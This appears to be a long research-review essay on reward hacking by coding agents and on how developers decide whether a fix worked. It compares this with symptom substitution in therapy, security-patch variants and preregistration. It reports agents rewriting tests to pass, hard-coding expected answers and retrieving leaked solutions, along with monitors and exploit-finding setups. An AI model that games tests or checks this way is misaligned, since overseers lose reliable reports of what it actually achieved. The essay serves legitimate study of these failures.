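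The two methods' loopholes had seemed about equally hard to close when judged one at a time, since each method's loopholes needed a similar number of separate patches. Only the shared rules revealed the overlap, so a count of "new loopholes" from the evolutionary search would have greatly overstated the number of different failures. The test reduces the role of judgement but doesn't remove it, because a model still had to judge which loopholes survived each rule.

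### What agents do when a route closes

The attackers in the verifier experiments had instructions to cheat. Coding agents in training usually don't, so their developers' reports give a better idea of what an ordinary agent does after a shortcut is closed.

Gui sorts the ways coding agents look for a known fix into three forms: searching for newer versions of the project, recovering hidden data from its records, and scanning files outside it. Each form covers several commands. An agent that switches commands after a block may therefore be using a new exploit if exploits are defined by command, but repeating the old one if they are defined by form.

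In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes what its agents did after such a fix. The team removed later versions from the projects' histories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed training runs on the cleaned tasks, where the model passed about 60% of the time overall.

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
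| Looking up an external fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a copy of the solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Agents still searched the histories in a fifth of runs, but those runs no longer had a higher pass rate, so the fix seems to have worked for that one leak. The failure was still present if it is defined more broadly as "finding the answer instead of working it out", because agents that retrieved solutions from elsewhere passed more often than average.

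These figures don't show that the fix pushed agents towards the other sources, because they don't include the rate of retrieval before the team cleaned the histories. Searching a project's history is also normal engineering, so some of the 21% were probably not looking for the answer.

The Qwen Team concluded that cleaning the environment was not enough, and added a filter for badly designed tasks and a monitor for how agents reach their answers. On three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Yet *The Verification Horizon* also describes reward hacking as "not a bug that can be patched".

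The two statements are compatible because the measured drop is for one model's recognisable hacks on one set of tasks, while the general statement is about any imperfect verifier and all the stronger models that developers will train against it. No result from a single model could refute the general statement. It would be much easier to test a prediction that the rate will climb back above, say, 5% when a stronger model trains against the same monitor.

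Developers can also aim a fix at a whole family of exploits. When the *Maco-RL* team removed leaked solutions, it cleared project histories, leftover build files, duplicate source folders and installed copies of the projects all at once. If the team had cleared only the histories, an agent could have turned to the build files instead.

Sometimes a model keeps trying to cheat even when cheating doesn't raise its score. In *SWE-Master* (2026), another project on training coding agents, the environment intercepted attempts to retrieve the known fix and returned a warning throughout training. When the researchers later removed this block, the model's scores fell slightly. They think the model had never learned to use these shortcuts well, so its attempts to cheat worked less often than ordinary problem-solving. The cheating was therefore still present after the block was removed if it is measured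 by attempts, but not if it is measured by extra reward.

An agent whose shortcut is blocked may also just do the task instead of looking for another shortcut. Thaman gives a single example, in which OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log. It found a file of precomputed answers left beside the task and copied them. After Thaman removed access to that file, the same model solved the task honestly.

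Thaman's overall results do not show how often agents looked for another exploit. Used alone, the four defences stopped 37%, 20%, 42% and 32% of exploits. If they worked independently, all four together would reduce the exploit rate from 6.5% to about 1.3%, but the actual rate was 0.8%. Substitution could explain this difference, because a single defence looks weaker if some blocked agents switch to an exploit that is still open. Thaman's explanation is that the defences cover different exploits, which could also produce the difference. Separate rates for each of the six exploit categories under each defence would help to distinguish the two explanations.

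The 0.8% also depends on which exploits the detection rules recognise. Thaman checked 100 runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But Thaman warns that the rules may miss new strategies, which agents are more likely to need once they face four new defences. The true rate after hardening could therefore be somewhat higher.

### Fixes that reach beyond the exploit they targeted

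So far the fixes have mostly changed a verifier or an environment. Training can change the model instead, which may also affect exploits that nobody penalised.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) give a model some numbers and ask it to combine them to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. It can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass, or by changing the problem to one it can solve. The researchers can check the arithmetic exactly, so they know when a pass is genuine.

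Even here, the label "reward hacking" covers different behaviors in two models. A seven-billion-parameter model first trained on example solutions that included a few cheats ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts, almost always by rewriting the test. A smaller model without those examples cheated in 61%, always by changing the target. Protecting only the test file would have appeared to stop nearly all of the larger model's cheating but none of the smaller model's.

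Khalifa and colleagues then trained the larger model with a penalty for cheating, which covered edits to either file. Cheating on the number puzzles fell below 20%. They also tested the model on two sets of ordinary programming problems, where it cheated by writing the expected answers to the visible tests straight into its program. This exploit became less common too, although the penalty had never applied to it. With the largest penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on the other.

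This is evidence that the penalty affected something broader than file tampering, such as a general willingness to take shortcuts. A count of edited files would have missed the improvement on other tasks, so defining a failure too narrowly can understate a fix's effect.

This result has limits. On the first set of problems, the original model had cheated in only 3% of passing solutions, so 15% was still a large increase. The experiment also compared a model trained with the penalty to one trained without it. Neither was already cheating habitually when that training began, so the experiment shows that the penalty partly prevented a habit from forming and spreading, not that it can remove an existing one. A second model did the labelling on the programming problems, and its agreement with human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.81.

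In the same experiment, a strict instruction not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster than the penalties did, but the share of puzzles the model really solved fell to zero. With a milder instruction, that share was about 40%. Removing the cheating examples before training began worked best, keeping cheating near zero and bringing genuine solutions to about 78%.

Whether inoculation prompting appears to have fixed the failure depends on when the model is tested. The model cheated almost every time during training, when its instructions explicitly described the loophole, and almost never after the researchers removed those instructions.

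### Who decides that a fix worked

Even after the failure category is defined, someone must verify that an exploit no longer works. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, compared a judge model's assessment with the results of running the tests.

Rajan calls a coding task hackable if its tests accept a program that behaves differently from the correct solution. Language models wrote extra tests for eight hackable tasks. A task counted as repaired only if every confirmed exploit failed at least one new test that the correct solution passed. The judge model classified seven of the eight tasks as repaired, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one met that standard. Most of the judge's errors in that trial involved tests that the correct solution failed, so those tests would have rejected honest solutions.

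Eight tasks is a small sample, and judge models may do better elsewhere. Still, the gap between seven and one is large enough to cast doubt on any claim of a successful fix that is based only on a judge model's rating.

The share of tasks that need fixing also depends on which model attacks them. Claude Sonnet 4 could hack 22% of 49 tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 could hack an average of 58% over three runs, and 71% in at least one run. If a maintainer measured the rate with the older model before a patch and the newer one after it, the failure could seem to have come back worse even though the patch had worked.

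Rajan also attacked SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark whose maintainers had already repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Of 100 sampled tasks, 23 were still hackable. At the level of the benchmark, the problem persisted after a large repair effort. But Rajan gives no rate from the same attack before the repair, so the 23 could be what remains of a much larger number, or loopholes that the maintainers never tried to close. Rajan produced a working test against the exploits found on all 23 tasks, though the tasks could have other exploits.

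### The verdicts side by side

The figures in the table are for the models and tasks described above.

| Study | Failure category | Verdict | Verdict at another level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, KernelBench | Fifteen publicly reported exploits | Gone from the eighth round | Any exploit: the system's hacker was still finding new ones after 14 rounds |
| Zhong and colleagues, Terminal Bench | Attempts at eight known exploits | Down from 50% to 39% | Tasks where at least one of the eight works: 100% to 92% |
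| Zeng and colleagues | Attempts at known exploits | Down from 95% to 5% | Attempts by an attacker who can read the verifier: 99% to 63% |
| Liu and colleagues | Any new loophole | Kept returning for 100 rounds | Loopholes as profitable as the best early ones: mostly gone |
| *The Verification Horizon* | Answers leaked through project histories | Searching no longer helps | Retrieving solutions from any source: still happens, and goes with more passes |
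| *SWE-Master* | Extra reward from retrieving known fixes | None, even without the block | Attempts to retrieve them: still happen |
| Thaman | Any of six kinds of exploit | Down from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs | At least one exploit in 500 runs: still almost certain |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Tampering with the puzzle's files | Down from 96% to below 20% | Writing in the answers to visible tests: 38% to 15%, against 3% before any training |
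| Rajan | Eight hackable tasks, as a judge model saw them | Seven repaired | The same tasks after running the tests: one repaired |

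## How have psychotherapy and software security decided whether a problem has returned?

Long before AI developers patched verifiers, psychotherapists and security engineers had to decide whether problems come back after treatment or repair. Therapists argued for decades over whether a new symptom replaces a cured one, mostly without agreeing on what would count as a replacement. Security engineers had to number the flaws they found, so they wrote rules for telling the flaws apart.

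### The prediction of symptom substitution

Behaviour therapy treats an unwanted behaviour directly, for instance by gradually exposing people with a phobia to the thing they fear. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychoanalysts objected that this left the real problem untreated. According to *Symptomverschiebung in der Verhaltenstherapie* (Jacobi, 1999), they thought that a symptom expresses a hidden cause, usually an unconscious conflict, and that if a therapist removes the symptom but leaves the conflict, the old symptom will come back or a new one will take its place. This is called symptom substitution. Hans Eysenck took the opposite extreme. He saw symptoms as learned habits with no hidden cause, and wrote, "Get rid of the symptom and you have eliminated the neurosis."

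The prediction resembles the nearest unblocked strategy argument because both hold that after a fix removes one product of an underlying cause, the cause produces another. The prediction also looks testable. Psyciencia's *¿Qué sucede cuando un síntoma deja de estar presente* quotes the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, who considered it risky in Popper's sense because psychoanalysts expected a new symptom and behaviour therapists did not.

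The early evidence came from case studies in which hypnosis suppressed a symptom and other symptoms appeared afterwards. Behaviour therapists attributed this to suggestion, and Jacobi notes that later research found that expectation considerably affected whether substitutes appeared.

### What counts as a substitute, and when must it appear?

In 1982 the psychologist Alan Kazdin argued that the concept was unfit for empirical testing. Jacobi lists five objections:

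- Nobody had said how to recognise a substitute, or even in whom to look for it. Strictly speaking, curing one person could produce a symptom in a relative.
- A substitute could take almost any form, including a physical complaint, a change of mood or trouble with other people.
- There was no deadline. A symptom that appeared years after the treatment would still fit the theory.
- A new problem might have nothing to do with the old one, or might have been there all along behind a more obvious symptom.
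- New symptoms do not have to be effects of treating symptoms. A symptom can also become independent of the disorder behind it, in which case removing it should produce no substitute.

Because the prediction specifies neither a form nor a deadline, it is as hard to refute as "some new exploit will get through eventually". Researchers can fix this by choosing a list of symptoms and an observation period. The last two objections need more than a definition, because they concern what would have happened without the treatment.

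Kazdin rejected the concept of symptom substitution and proposed studying "response covariation", which covers any pattern in which changing one problem changes others, for better or worse. Jacobi reports that Kazdin's model never caught on. Eelen (2018), in *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development*, a translated lecture from 1980, was less dismissive and thought the concept could be tested if someone first specified what a symptom is, and when and in what form a substitute would appear. Without those specifications, other explanations would fit any new problem equally well.

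Few people ran such a test. In *Whatever happened to symptom substitution?*, Tryon (2008) wrote that researchers had abandoned the question without answering it, partly because substitution did not seem to occur and partly because the methodological problems deterred them. Tryon thought the question was still testable. But according to Psyciencia's summary of the paper, thousands of existing trials could not answer it, because a trial of a phobia treatment usually checks afterwards only for phobias and would miss a new eating disorder.

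Even in studies that looked for substitution, the result can depend on how broadly one defines failure. One study in Tryon's review followed ten people whose difficulty in walking was a symptom of conversion disorder, in which psychological distress is thought to cause physical symptoms. All ten walked normally by the end of behaviour therapy. Over the next 7 to 36 months, two went back to using a wheelchair some of the time, but nobody developed a different disorder. The therapy failed in two of the ten patients if failure means either the old symptom or a new one, which is what the psychoanalysts had predicted, but in none if only new symptoms count.

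Tryon made the same distinction in rejecting a supposed case of substitution. A man slimmed from 131 kg to 77 kg, divorced, remarried, became miserable and regained weight. Tryon called this a repetition of the old problem and not a substitution, and pointed out that the man was fully aware of what was making him unhappy.

Two psychoanalytic authors reported a second case, which is harder to dismiss, of a four-year-old boy who received behaviour therapy for thumb-sucking. He had not been wetting the bed, but he did so twice in the first week of treatment and every night in the second. When treatment stopped, the bed-wetting fell to four nights a week and the thumb-sucking returned. Tryon answered that thumb-sucking is natural in young children and that nobody had shown it to be a symptom of an underlying disorder, so the bed-wetting couldn't be a substitute symptom. It could have been a reaction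 to the stress of an ill-advised treatment.

That reply may be right about the psychoanalytic theory, but it doesn't answer the parents' question. The timing suggests that treating one problem caused another, although a few weeks in one child's life are weak evidence. A parent who wants to know whether the treatment has harmful side effects would count the bed-wetting, whether or not it is related to an unconscious conflict.

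The strongest claim on the psychoanalysts' side also rests on case reports. *Behavior therapy as a test of psychoanalytic theory* describes four patients who developed radically new symptoms after intensive behaviour therapy. It suggests that this happens in a small minority of patients who do not learn better psychological defences, and that psychoanalytic theory may help to predict which symptoms they will develop. This is much weaker than the original claim, and testing it would require knowing how many similar patients develop new symptoms without behaviour therapy.

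### A trial with a control group

Tics are sudden movements or sounds, such as blinking, jerking the head or making a simple noise. People with Tourette's disorder have several, and their tics come and go without treatment. Observers can count tics, which makes them convenient for studying substitution. But because new tics are common anyway, a new tic after treatment is by itself only weak evidence of substitution.

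*An Empirical Examination of Symptom Substitution Associated with Behavior Therapy* (Peterson, McGuire and colleagues, 2016) combined data from two earlier trials, covering 134 children and 94 adults with Tourette's or a similar disorder. The trials had randomly assigned 116 patients to behaviour therapy and 112 to supportive therapy, each with eight sessions over ten weeks. In behaviour therapy, patients learned to make a movement incompatible with the tic, such as tensing the opposite muscles, and worked through their tics starting with the most bothersome. In supportive therapy, therapists gave patients information and encouragement but were told not to advise them on managing tics.

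Evaluators who didn't know which therapy a patient was receiving asked about new bothersome tics after five and ten weeks. The researchers then compared each reported tic with a checklist from the patient's earlier assessments and treated any tic already on it as an old one that had become more bothersome. This comparison addressed Kazdin's worry about problems that were there all along, and the ten-week assessment set a time limit for identifying new tics.

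Peterson and colleagues looked for four signs of substitution: new tics, adverse events such as a marked worsening of tics, changes in tic medication, and worsening of other psychiatric symptoms. They had data on the fourth only for the children.

| Measure | Behaviour therapy | Supportive therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one new bothersome tic | 62% | 55% |
| Average number of new bothersome tics | 1.25 | 1.26 |
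| Patients whose tics worsened beyond the usual fluctuations | 5 | 8 |
| Patients who changed tic medication | 2 | 5 |
| Attention, obsessive, disruptive, depressive and anxiety symptoms (children) | Improved | Improved |

Peterson and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of these measures. Behaviour therapy had clearly had an effect, so substitutes had an opportunity to appear. Evaluators rated 45% of the behaviour therapy patients as much improved or better, compared with 13% in supportive therapy.

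Within ten weeks of starting behaviour therapy, 62% of patients developed a new tic, but so did 55% of patients in the control group, who learned no techniques for controlling tics. Without that baseline, the 62% figure could have looked like strong evidence of symptom substitution.

Patients in behaviour therapy gained no more new tics than the others. Across both groups, 51% of patients who completely lost a bothersome tic in the first five weeks gained a new one in the same period, compared with 36% of those who didn't lose one. Without the comparison between groups, this result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that treating one tic causes another to replace it, as psychoanalysts predicted. Within behaviour therapy, the disappearance of a tic that the therapist had targeted was not significantly associated with a new one. Peterson and colleagues attribute the pattern to the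 natural waxing and waning of tics. People whose tics change a lot will lose and gain more of them.

This was a secondary analysis of trials designed to test whether behaviour therapy reduces tics, and the question about substitution came afterwards. Random assignment still makes the groups comparable, but 228 people are not enough to rule out a modest effect. The difference of seven percentage points in the table's top row has a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +19 points, so the data are compatible with behaviour therapy causing a new tic in nearly one in five patients. Counting new tics is more informative than recording only whether a patient had any, as was also true of exploits. The counts make an increase of more than about 0.4 new tics per patient unlikely.

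The ten-week limit also means the trial can't rule out substitutes that appeared later. Only patients who had responded to treatment were assessed again at six months.

Peterson and colleagues concede that a true test of the theory would compare behaviour therapy with psychoanalytic treatment, which is supposed to resolve the underlying conflict. They cite a bulimia trial that made this comparison. After two years, patients who had received cognitive-behavioural therapy were doing better than those in psychoanalytic therapy, with no evidence of symptom substitution. Supportive therapy is still a good comparison for testing only whether removing symptoms produces new ones, because it left most patients' symptoms largely in place.

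A psychoanalyst could still argue that tics don't come from unconscious conflicts, so there was no reason to expect substitute symptoms. Tryon made the same kind of argument about thumb-sucking. If this argument rules out the boy's bed-wetting as evidence for symptom substitution, it also weakens the tic trial as evidence against symptom substitution.

### How far are exploits like symptoms?

The design of the tic trial applies to AI better than its result does. Exploits come and go for reasons unrelated to a fix, just as tics do for reasons unrelated to therapy, so developers need a comparison, as Peterson and colleagues did. Developers can make a better one because, although no patient can try both therapies from the same starting point, copies of one model can be run against the old and new verifiers on the same day, as many times as the budget allows.

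The absence of substitution in Tourette's disorder is very weak evidence that agents won't replace one exploit with another. Patients gain nothing by developing a new tic, whereas an agent in training earns reward for every exploit that passes, so it has an incentive to replace one that stops working.

Problem behaviours that achieve something for the person are a closer parallel. In experiments with school-aged children with severe intellectual disabilities, blocking one such behaviour increased others that served the same function. Jacobi's definition of symptom substitution would include this. It counts a new behaviour as a substitute if therapy didn't change the conditions that maintained the old one, and those conditions now maintain the new one. Jacobi distinguishes substitution from a relapse, in which the old problem returns, and from a new onset with a different cause.

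That definition is easier to apply to AI than to a psychoanalytic patient. Jacobi thinks a main weakness of the psychoanalytic account is that nobody can observe the supposed causes directly. Developers usually know what reward they gave and can check whether a new exploit earned it. But when a finished model cheats without receiving a reward, they have to infer the cause from its behaviour, as a therapist does.

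### Zero-days that resemble patched flaws

Security engineers can read the program, so they can often establish exactly how a new flaw relates to an old one. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Stone (2022), of Google's zero-day research team Project Zero, reviewed the 18 zero-days that researchers had detected and disclosed in 2022 up to 15 June. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and four of these were variants of zero-days from 2021.

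"Variant" covered several different relationships:

- **Another path to the same root cause.** In a component of Windows and in the Chromium browser, engineers had blocked the route that a demonstration attack took through the program. They had not repaired the underlying mistake, and attackers reached it by another route.
- **A fix that later came undone.** Engineers repaired a flaw in the browser engine WebKit in 2013, but a change in 2016 undid the repair, and attackers were exploiting the flaw in 2022. A repair to Windows also came undone, which reopened a flaw known as PetitPotam.
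- **The same bug elsewhere.** A flaw in Google's Pixel phones repeated a bug from a different part of the Linux system.
- **A check that was too weak.** Apple's engineers had stopped an iPhone flaw by rejecting sizes above a maximum, but they hadn't set a minimum.

Stone lists an earlier flaw for each of the other three variants, in Windows, Chromium and the workplace software Confluence, but does not describe how the two are related. The number of zero-days that "came back" therefore depends on which relationships count as a return.

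| Meaning of "came back" | Zero-days, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| An old fix came undone | At least 2 |
| An old fix came undone or had never fully closed the flaw | At least 5 |
| The new flaw is a variant of any patched flaw | At least 9 |
| Attackers found another zero-day | 18 |

Stone chooses the third row because defenders who discover an attack want to force the attackers to start from scratch by finding a new flaw, learning unfamiliar code and developing a new method. A variant saves the attackers much of that work, even if it is in a different part of the system. The category therefore follows from what the fix was meant to achieve. It would be too broad for judging whether an engineer made the change correctly, because a correct repair to one part of Linux does not fix a copy of the bug elsewhere.

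The different relationships also need different remedies. A test that repeats the old attack after every update should catch an update that undoes the fix. It wouldn't catch another path to the same root cause, so Stone recommends analysing the root cause before writing the patch and then searching for similar flaws. A report that gives only the total of nine doesn't show which of these remedies would have helped.

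Nine out of 18 is the share of detected attacks that used a variant of a patched flaw. It doesn't measure how often patches fail, because it leaves out the patched flaws that never produced a variant. If vendors had patched 1,000 flaws that attackers might have revisited (an invented figure), nine variants would mean that fewer than 1% came back in those months. Stone's list also omits attacks that nobody detected.

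These cases don't have Kazdin's problem with deadlines. The attacks came six years after WebKit's repair was undone, but engineers can still compare the code to decide whether the problem returned. They could do the same with a verifier, but not with a habit learned in training, which has no lines of code to compare.

### One number for each separate fix

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public list of known flaws, each with an identifying number. Under its rules, two flaws get separate numbers if engineers could fix one without fixing the other. The organisations that assign the numbers don't have to agree on what caused the flaws or what attackers might do with them.

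This rule produces narrow categories. All nine variants on Stone's list have their own CVE numbers, including the two whose old fixes were undone. If a flaw counted as returning only when its old number became active again, no flaw would have returned in the first half of 2022. The Chromium flaw that attackers reached by another route is related to numbered flaws from 2016 and 2021. Its 2022 fix was incomplete, so the remaining flaw got another number. Someone else might count these four numbered flaws as one recurring problem.

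The narrow rule suits the list's purpose, because system administrators need to know whether their software contains each particular repair. If the flaw left by an incomplete fix kept its old number, people who had installed that fix would believe they were safe. But the rule is meant for identifying flaws, so it can't be used to judge whether a fix achieved its aim.

The three cheats on task 1219 would count as three flaws under the CVE rule, because maintainers can patch each one separately. Counting them separately is reasonable for tracking patches, but works poorly for judging a broader claim, such as that agents can no longer fake the display.

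The rule is harder to apply to changes in a model, because nobody knows in advance which behaviours a penalty will affect, and therefore which ones can be fixed separately. When Khalifa and colleagues penalised file tampering, their model also hard-coded expected answers into its programs less often.

### Four levels of weakness

A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), classifies the types of mistake that lead to flaws. It arranges most of them in four levels of increasing detail. The table shows one branch down to path traversal, in which an attacker supplies a file name that leads outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in.

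| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | The most general theme | Improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | A mistake in abstract terms, usually independent of any language or technology | Use of an incorrectly resolved name or reference |
| Base | A mistake in enough detail to suggest how to detect and prevent it | Path traversal |
| Variant | A mistake tied to a particular technology or a very specific form | Path traversal with a name that begins by going up one folder |

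("Variant" here means the most detailed type of weakness, whereas Stone uses it for a new flaw that is closely related to an old one.)

CWE's guidance is to label a flaw at the base or variant level whenever there is enough information. Its entry for the class "improper input validation" discourages people from using that label for actual flaws, because reports with little information often use it when a more specific label would fit. The entry also describes the label as not useful for trend analysis. Many attacks involve input that a program should have rejected, so a rise in "improper input validation" flaws might come from more path traversal, more malicious database commands or just vaguer reports, and each would call for a different response. A rise in "reward hacking" would be just as hard to interpret.

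Even the most detailed CWE label can't establish a recurrence by itself. Path traversal flaws in two unrelated programs share a label, but neither is a recurrence of the other. Anyone claiming a recurrence also has to specify the system and what the fix was protecting. Security engineers can usually do this because a program has an owner, a version and a boundary that attackers shouldn't cross.

The levels also took years of work on a very large number of recorded flaws, so copying them would not be enough to make exploit families for AI reliable.

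### Attacking the repair

In *P2PATCH*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) measured how often a patch fails when someone attacks it, a fraction that Stone's figures leave out. Their main example is a path traversal flaw in plexus-utils, a software library that unpacks archives. In 2016 its maintainers added a check that each unpacked file's path began with the path of the target folder. This stopped the reported attack, but the check only compared the text of the paths, so if the target was "photos", a neighbouring folder called "photos-old" passed too. The maintainers closed this gap in 2025, more than nine years later.

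There was no check before 2016, so the neighbouring folder had been open from the start and the first fix didn't cover it. The gap was therefore not a case of substitution. Kazdin asked whether a "new" problem was present all along, and here anyone can settle that question by running the second attack on the original program.

P2Patch uses two language-model agents, an exploiter and a patcher:

1. The exploiter turns a description of a known flaw into a working attack.
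2. The patcher changes the program until that attack fails.
3. The exploiter attacks the patched program and looks for a different way to exploit the same flaw.
4. If it succeeds, the patcher has to block the new attack as well, and the exploiter tries again, for up to four rounds.

The researchers defined "the same flaw" before the runs. A new attack counted if it involved the same reported weakness and crossed the same security boundary, even if it used different data, a different encoding or a different route. This definition is broader than CVE's but narrower than "any attack on this program". A separate program, rather than the agents themselves, runs each attack and records whether it worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. Without the inconclusive category, an attack that failed because the test equipment broke would be recorded as blocked by the patch.

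Iranmanesh and colleagues ran the system on 101 known flaws in Java, C and C++ programs, using Claude Haiku 4.5 for both agents. In 41 of the 101 runs, the exploiter got past a patch that had already blocked the original attack. It found 68 such bypasses in total. Its success rate didn't fall as the patches accumulated:

| Round | Patches attacked | Share bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 41% |
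| 2 | 41 | 37% |
| 3 | 15 | 53% |
| 4 | 8 | 50% |

The later rounds include only programs whose previous patch had failed, so they probably contain the hardest flaws to fix, and the numbers are small. These results don't show that patching is futile, since 60 of the 101 runs had no bypass.

The 41% figure could be too high or too low, depending on what it is meant to measure. The system rejected attacks that merely repeated an earlier command, but it did not automatically check whether a new attack differed in substance. Some of the 68 bypasses may be old attacks in a new encoding, so Iranmanesh and colleagues call 41% an upper bound on the share of runs with a truly distinct bypass. As an estimate of how many patches were incomplete, 41% may be too low, because the exploiter had a limited number of attempts and was still finding bypasses in four runs when the last round ended.

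Researchers also tested the final patches on attacks they had written by hand and kept out of the repair process. A single repair attempt, with no attacks to learn from, blocked an average of 78.1% of the attacks that the official fix blocks, and the full process blocked 84.7%. For attacks that still worked after the official fix, the rates were 42.1% and 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from the repeated attacks rather than from starting with a working example. Like the results of Zeng and colleagues on verifiers, this suggests that patching one attack at a time can protect against others that the patcher never saw.

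Fixes written by human engineers can also be incomplete. For 40 of the 101 flaws, the researchers found at least one attack that the official fix didn't block, and maintainers later closed 14 of these gaps. The 101 flaws weren't a random sample, so 40% isn't an estimate of how often official fixes in general are incomplete.

P2Patch is the closest of these cases to a patched verifier. A verifier is a program, and an exploit gets past it much as an attack gets past a security check. P2Patch's two agents also do the same jobs as the hacker and fixer that Zhong and colleagues used. Many verifier patches that block only the exploit they were written for will probably have gaps too.

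But the exploiter had instructions to find a bypass, so the 41%, like the attack rates on verifiers, measures how often there was a gap to find. Unlike someone trying to break into a computer, an agent can also succeed legitimately, by doing the task. A patch that leaves a gap may therefore still end the cheating if it makes the next exploit harder than the task.

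## How can the category be fixed before the results are seen?

Iranmanesh and colleagues decided what would count as the same flaw before they ran any attacks on their patched programs. Someone who reads the logs before deciding which events resemble the old failure can unintentionally reach almost any verdict.

### Choices made after the results

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explained how this happens to honest researchers. They distinguish four ways of testing a hypothesis:

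1. Run the only test available.
2. Choose one test from many before seeing the data.
3. Run one test, but one that the researcher would have chosen differently if the data had come out differently.
4. Run many tests and report the best result.

People usually worry about researchers who run many tests and report the best result. Gelman and Loken think that many researchers choose their test after seeing the data but believe they chose it in advance, because they ran only one.

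One of their examples is a study reporting that women at peak fertility were more likely to wear red or pink. The researchers counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as peak fertility. A similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the other days. An effect for red alone, or for pink alone, would also have fitted the theory. Each choice was reasonable, but the researchers could have made other reasonable choices if the data had been different.

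Failure categories allow the same freedom. Suppose a critic of the patch on task 1219 could reasonably call any of three exploit families "the same failure", and would take three events in 500 runs as evidence that it came back. Each family averages one event per 500 runs, with or without the patch. If the critic picks a family in advance, the chance of seeing at least three events in it is 8%. If the critic picks whichever family looks worst afterwards, the chance rises to 22%, or 57% with ten families to choose from. The maintainers could also choose afterwards, since there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three families has no events, and they could say that this was the one they meant to fix.

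Preregistration means committing to hypotheses, methods and an analysis plan before collecting the data. It replaces the third kind of test with the second. Researchers can still look for unexpected patterns afterwards, but they have to label these findings exploratory, meaning they still need to be tested on new data.

### Preregistration in AI research

AI researchers have been slow to adopt preregistration. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, but AI journals and conferences still did not require it when *Reproducibility* (2025) appeared.

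Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that researchers should preregister these experiments. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the prompt and the treatment of outliers. Some showed strong anchoring, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models that happened to agree and presented them as a robustness check.

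Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that low costs make it easier to try many versions and report only one. This point applies even more to failure categories, because recounting the failures in old logs under a new definition takes almost no time or money.

Low costs also let researchers run the whole experiment and register it afterwards. Researchers who use Vaccaro's template are supposed to disclose their pilot runs, which works only if they are honest. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a stricter method. Researchers register their plan along with rules for which future models qualify, then run the experiment on the first qualifying model released afterwards, which they could not have tested before registering.

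Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models had to judge whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, so a substantial share of "AI" answers had to be wrong. A prompt or setting that produced the false result on one model failed to do so on the next in 73.9% of cases on this task and 72.7% on the other. In a preregistered test, six of the seven set-ups that had produced a false result on the previous model failed to do so on the new one.

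Their method suits a claim that a failure will return in future models. It is less suitable for judging a patch, because a new model may cheat more or less than the old one for reasons unrelated to the patch. The maintainers would also have to run the new model on the unpatched task.

At least one team has preregistered predictions about reward hacking. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models against a weak verifier, while a stronger one checked some of the outputs that passed and penalised any cheating. Before 16 of the runs, they predicted whether cheating would stop and set thresholds for judging the result. Cheating counted as suppressed if its rate was below 2% over the last ten training steps, and as persisting if the rate was 10% or more.

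Thirteen of the 16 predictions held. The other three runs ended between the thresholds, at 2.19%, 3.44% and 7.9%, each nearer to the predicted side. Without fixed thresholds, the researchers could easily have called 2.19% "nearly eliminated" and 7.9% "persistent", and claimed that all 16 predictions held. Thirteen is still a good score, though they did not check whether a simple rule would have done as well.

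### The AI Incident Database's rule for variants

Preregistration requires researchers to choose a category before they see the results, but they still have to decide which one. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, face this problem whenever similar events occur. By March 2026, the database held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

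McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a rule for repeated events. Their example is the facial recognition that Israeli security forces use on Palestinians at checkpoints. If someone reported every misidentification, the editors could not investigate each one as a new incident. They would therefore record an event as a "variant" of a known incident if it meets three conditions:

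- It has the same causative factors.
- It produces similar harms.
- It involves the same intelligent systems.

Each variant gets its own number under the original incident, so people can cite a single event or the whole group. Editors can check the conditions one at a time and apply them to events that nobody foresaw. The rule for numbering security flaws separates any two flaws that engineers could fix independently, whereas this rule groups events that share a cause.

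The wording still leaves room for disagreement. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) relays an example of two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle and similar harms. In one the vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other it misidentified a stop sign. The second accident is a variant of the first if it is enough to describe both causes as "the vehicle misread its surroundings", but not if the description has to include what the vehicle misread.

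Later descriptions have also loosened the rule. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) describes a variant as an event with *similar* causes, harms and system characteristics. If a new model fakes packages on task 1219, the original rule would exclude the event because the system is different, but the looser rule might include it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still asks whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

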